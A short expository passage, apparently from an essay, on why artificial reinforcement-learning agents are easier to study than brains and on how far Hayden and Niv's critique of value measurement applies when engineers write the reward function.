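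Artificial networks differ from brains in several ways, most of which make them easier to study. Researchers can record every unit and return the agent to the same moment a thousand times, trying a different intervention each time. A network with frozen weights doesn't get tired or full, so any slow change in its activations has to come from its inputs or its memory. Hayden and Niv's complaint that value has no independent measure is much less serious when engineers wrote the reward function and can measure the return directly. They can check whether a critic's estimate of 8.1 is correct, but nobody can do the same for the value a monkey places on grape juice. The complaint still applies to what the agent pursues, because engineers have to infer that from its choices, just as neuroscientists do with a monkey.
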